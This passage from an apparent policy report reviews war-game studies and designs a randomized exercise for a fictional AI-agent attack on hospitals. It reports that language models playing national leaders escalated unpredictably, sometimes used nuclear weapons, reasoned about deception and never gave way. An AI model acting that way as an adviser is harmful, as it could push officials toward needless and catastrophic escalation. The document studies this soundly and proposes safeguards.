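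None of these AI games was a controlled experiment. RAND ran the same scenario four times with different players and small changes, so it can list what the players needed but can't show that meeting any of those needs would improve their decisions. RAND suggests that future players might get a fast attribution tool or a ready-made playbook. Giving the tool or playbook to only half the teams would make the game an experiment.

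### Language models as leaders

Human players are expensive, so researchers have also had language models make the decisions. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera and colleagues (2024) had five models each play the leaders of eight invented countries. All five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and on rare occasions they used nuclear weapons. Those models are now several generations old, so the study is mainly of historical interest.

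In *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024), teams of national security experts, 214 people in all, handled a fictional crisis between the United States and China, and models then simulated the same teams. The models' overall choices were fairly similar to the experts', but they could be more aggressive, and they varied with the model and how the researchers set up the task. Telling a model that the players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference. The simulated discussions were also unnaturally harmonious, so they are a poor substitute for discussions in a real cabinet, where the health minister and the cyber commander may disagree.

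In *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne (2026) of King's College London set three newer models against one another in 21 simulated nuclear crises. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. The models reasoned in sophisticated ways about deception and their opponents' beliefs, but none ever chose to give way. One model, GPT-5.2, was fairly restrained in open-ended games but much more aggressive when it faced a deadline.

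Developers have since replaced these models, so a minister can't infer from the 95 per cent figure how a current model would behave. Models may also treat an invented war as a contest to win, and 21 games is a small sample. The models' sensitivity to wording and deadlines is more worrying, because an official in a real crisis will write a hurried question and mention the time limit.

B could safely use AI to search logs, translate messages and look for explanations that its analysts had missed. If ministers also want advice on a response, they should ask for the strongest case against each option, put the question in several ways and to more than one model, and treat any disagreement as a warning. Above all, they should write down their own view before they consult the AI.

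It is also unclear how such advice affects the people who receive it. The European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* calls for more experimental war games on how AI influences human decision-makers. A simple one would give half the teams an AI adviser that is sometimes wrong and count how often those teams follow its wrong advice.

### Why real ministers may act differently

Most players are volunteers, and many have never advised a government. In Schneider and colleagues' nuclear game, 71 per cent were American, 18 per cent were students or early in their careers, and only about one in six claimed nuclear expertise. Nobody dies or loses an election because of a bad decision in a game. One player in that game reported being "overruled and impeached" for wanting to use nuclear weapons, but the consequences were milder than they would be in office.

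The script also removes difficulties that a real cabinet would have. The teams in the nuclear game had no opponent, so no one retaliated. RAND's players learned who the culprit was from the scenario, but a real cabinet can't count on finding out.

These conditions could bias the results either way. Players may be bolder because nothing is at stake, or more cautious because researchers are watching. But the same artificial conditions apply to every group in an experiment, so a difference between groups is more trustworthy than the overall numbers. If an exploit makes players more aggressive, it may well do the same to ministers, but the fact that 9 per cent of teams in the second scenario used nuclear weapons doesn't show that 9 per cent of real cabinets would.

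### An exercise for the hospital case

An experiment with the hospital case could test whether the kind of advance plan that RAND's players wanted would improve a cabinet's decisions.

Each team has six players, who play B's prime minister, foreign minister, health minister, attorney general, intelligence chief and cyber commander. A facilitator answers questions for A's government and the developer from a script. Half the teams, chosen at random, receive a ten-page playbook. It contains the response ladder, the level of certainty needed for each step, and a rule that B must present its evidence to the accused government before punishing it. The other teams receive ten pages about hospital networks, so that both groups have the same amount to read.

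Every team receives the same evidence at the same time, and has half an hour for each decision:

| Time in the game | What the team learns | What it has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1, 05:15 | 40 hospitals are down and one patient has died. A says the cloud company will cut off the agents by 06:30. | Whether to disable the servers in A now |
| Day 1, 15:00 | The hospitals are working again, but three patients have died. Analysts know the servers and the model but not the operator. | What to do and say that evening |
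| Day 3, 09:00 | The developer's logs show no human order. A newspaper blames A's intelligence service, citing one anonymous source. | Whether to change the response |
| Day 30, 09:00 | Intercepted messages show that A's intelligence service sent the agents. Analysts are 95 per cent sure. A refuses to pay compensation. | Whether to impose costs on A |

The war game includes the last decision because a playbook that always advised ministers to do nothing would seem to work very well for the first three days. The new evidence on day 30 would not mean that restraint on day 3 was a mistake, because B could not have known at that point.

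Before each discussion, players privately write down how likely they think it is that A's government is guilty. The researchers also record which rung the team chooses, whether it asked A for an explanation first, and whether its plan included a condition for ending the response. People who don't know which teams had the playbook grade the written plans.

The researchers should publish their definition of failure before the first game. The main measure could be the share of teams that make a serious mistake in the first three days, either by disabling the servers at 05:15 while A's promise still stands or by going to rung 4 or higher against A's government. The playbook fails if teams using it make these mistakes as often as the other teams, or if they are less willing than the other teams to freeze A's assets on day 30, when the evidence is strong and A has refused to make amends.

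Four games would be far too few to show whether the playbook reduces serious mistakes. Suppose half the teams without a playbook make a serious mistake, compared with a quarter of the teams with one. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level, the researchers would need about 58 teams in each group, or 116 in all. That is almost exactly the number in the nuclear game, so it is feasible with volunteers. A government could not supply 116 teams of ministers, but a few further sessions with real ministers would show which pages of the playbook they misread or ignore.

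The game still assumes that A's message arrives before 05:15, which is the part most likely to go wrong. No playbook for B's cabinet could make up for a delay like the one in the Australian case, so sending the message needs a separate drill with the people who would do it. With the agreement of the company's leaders and both governments, a tester sets off a harmless alarm at the developer without warning the staff on duty. Observers then time the news as it passes from the engineers to A's government and on to B's duty officer. The drill fails if the news takes more than two hours to reach the duty officer.
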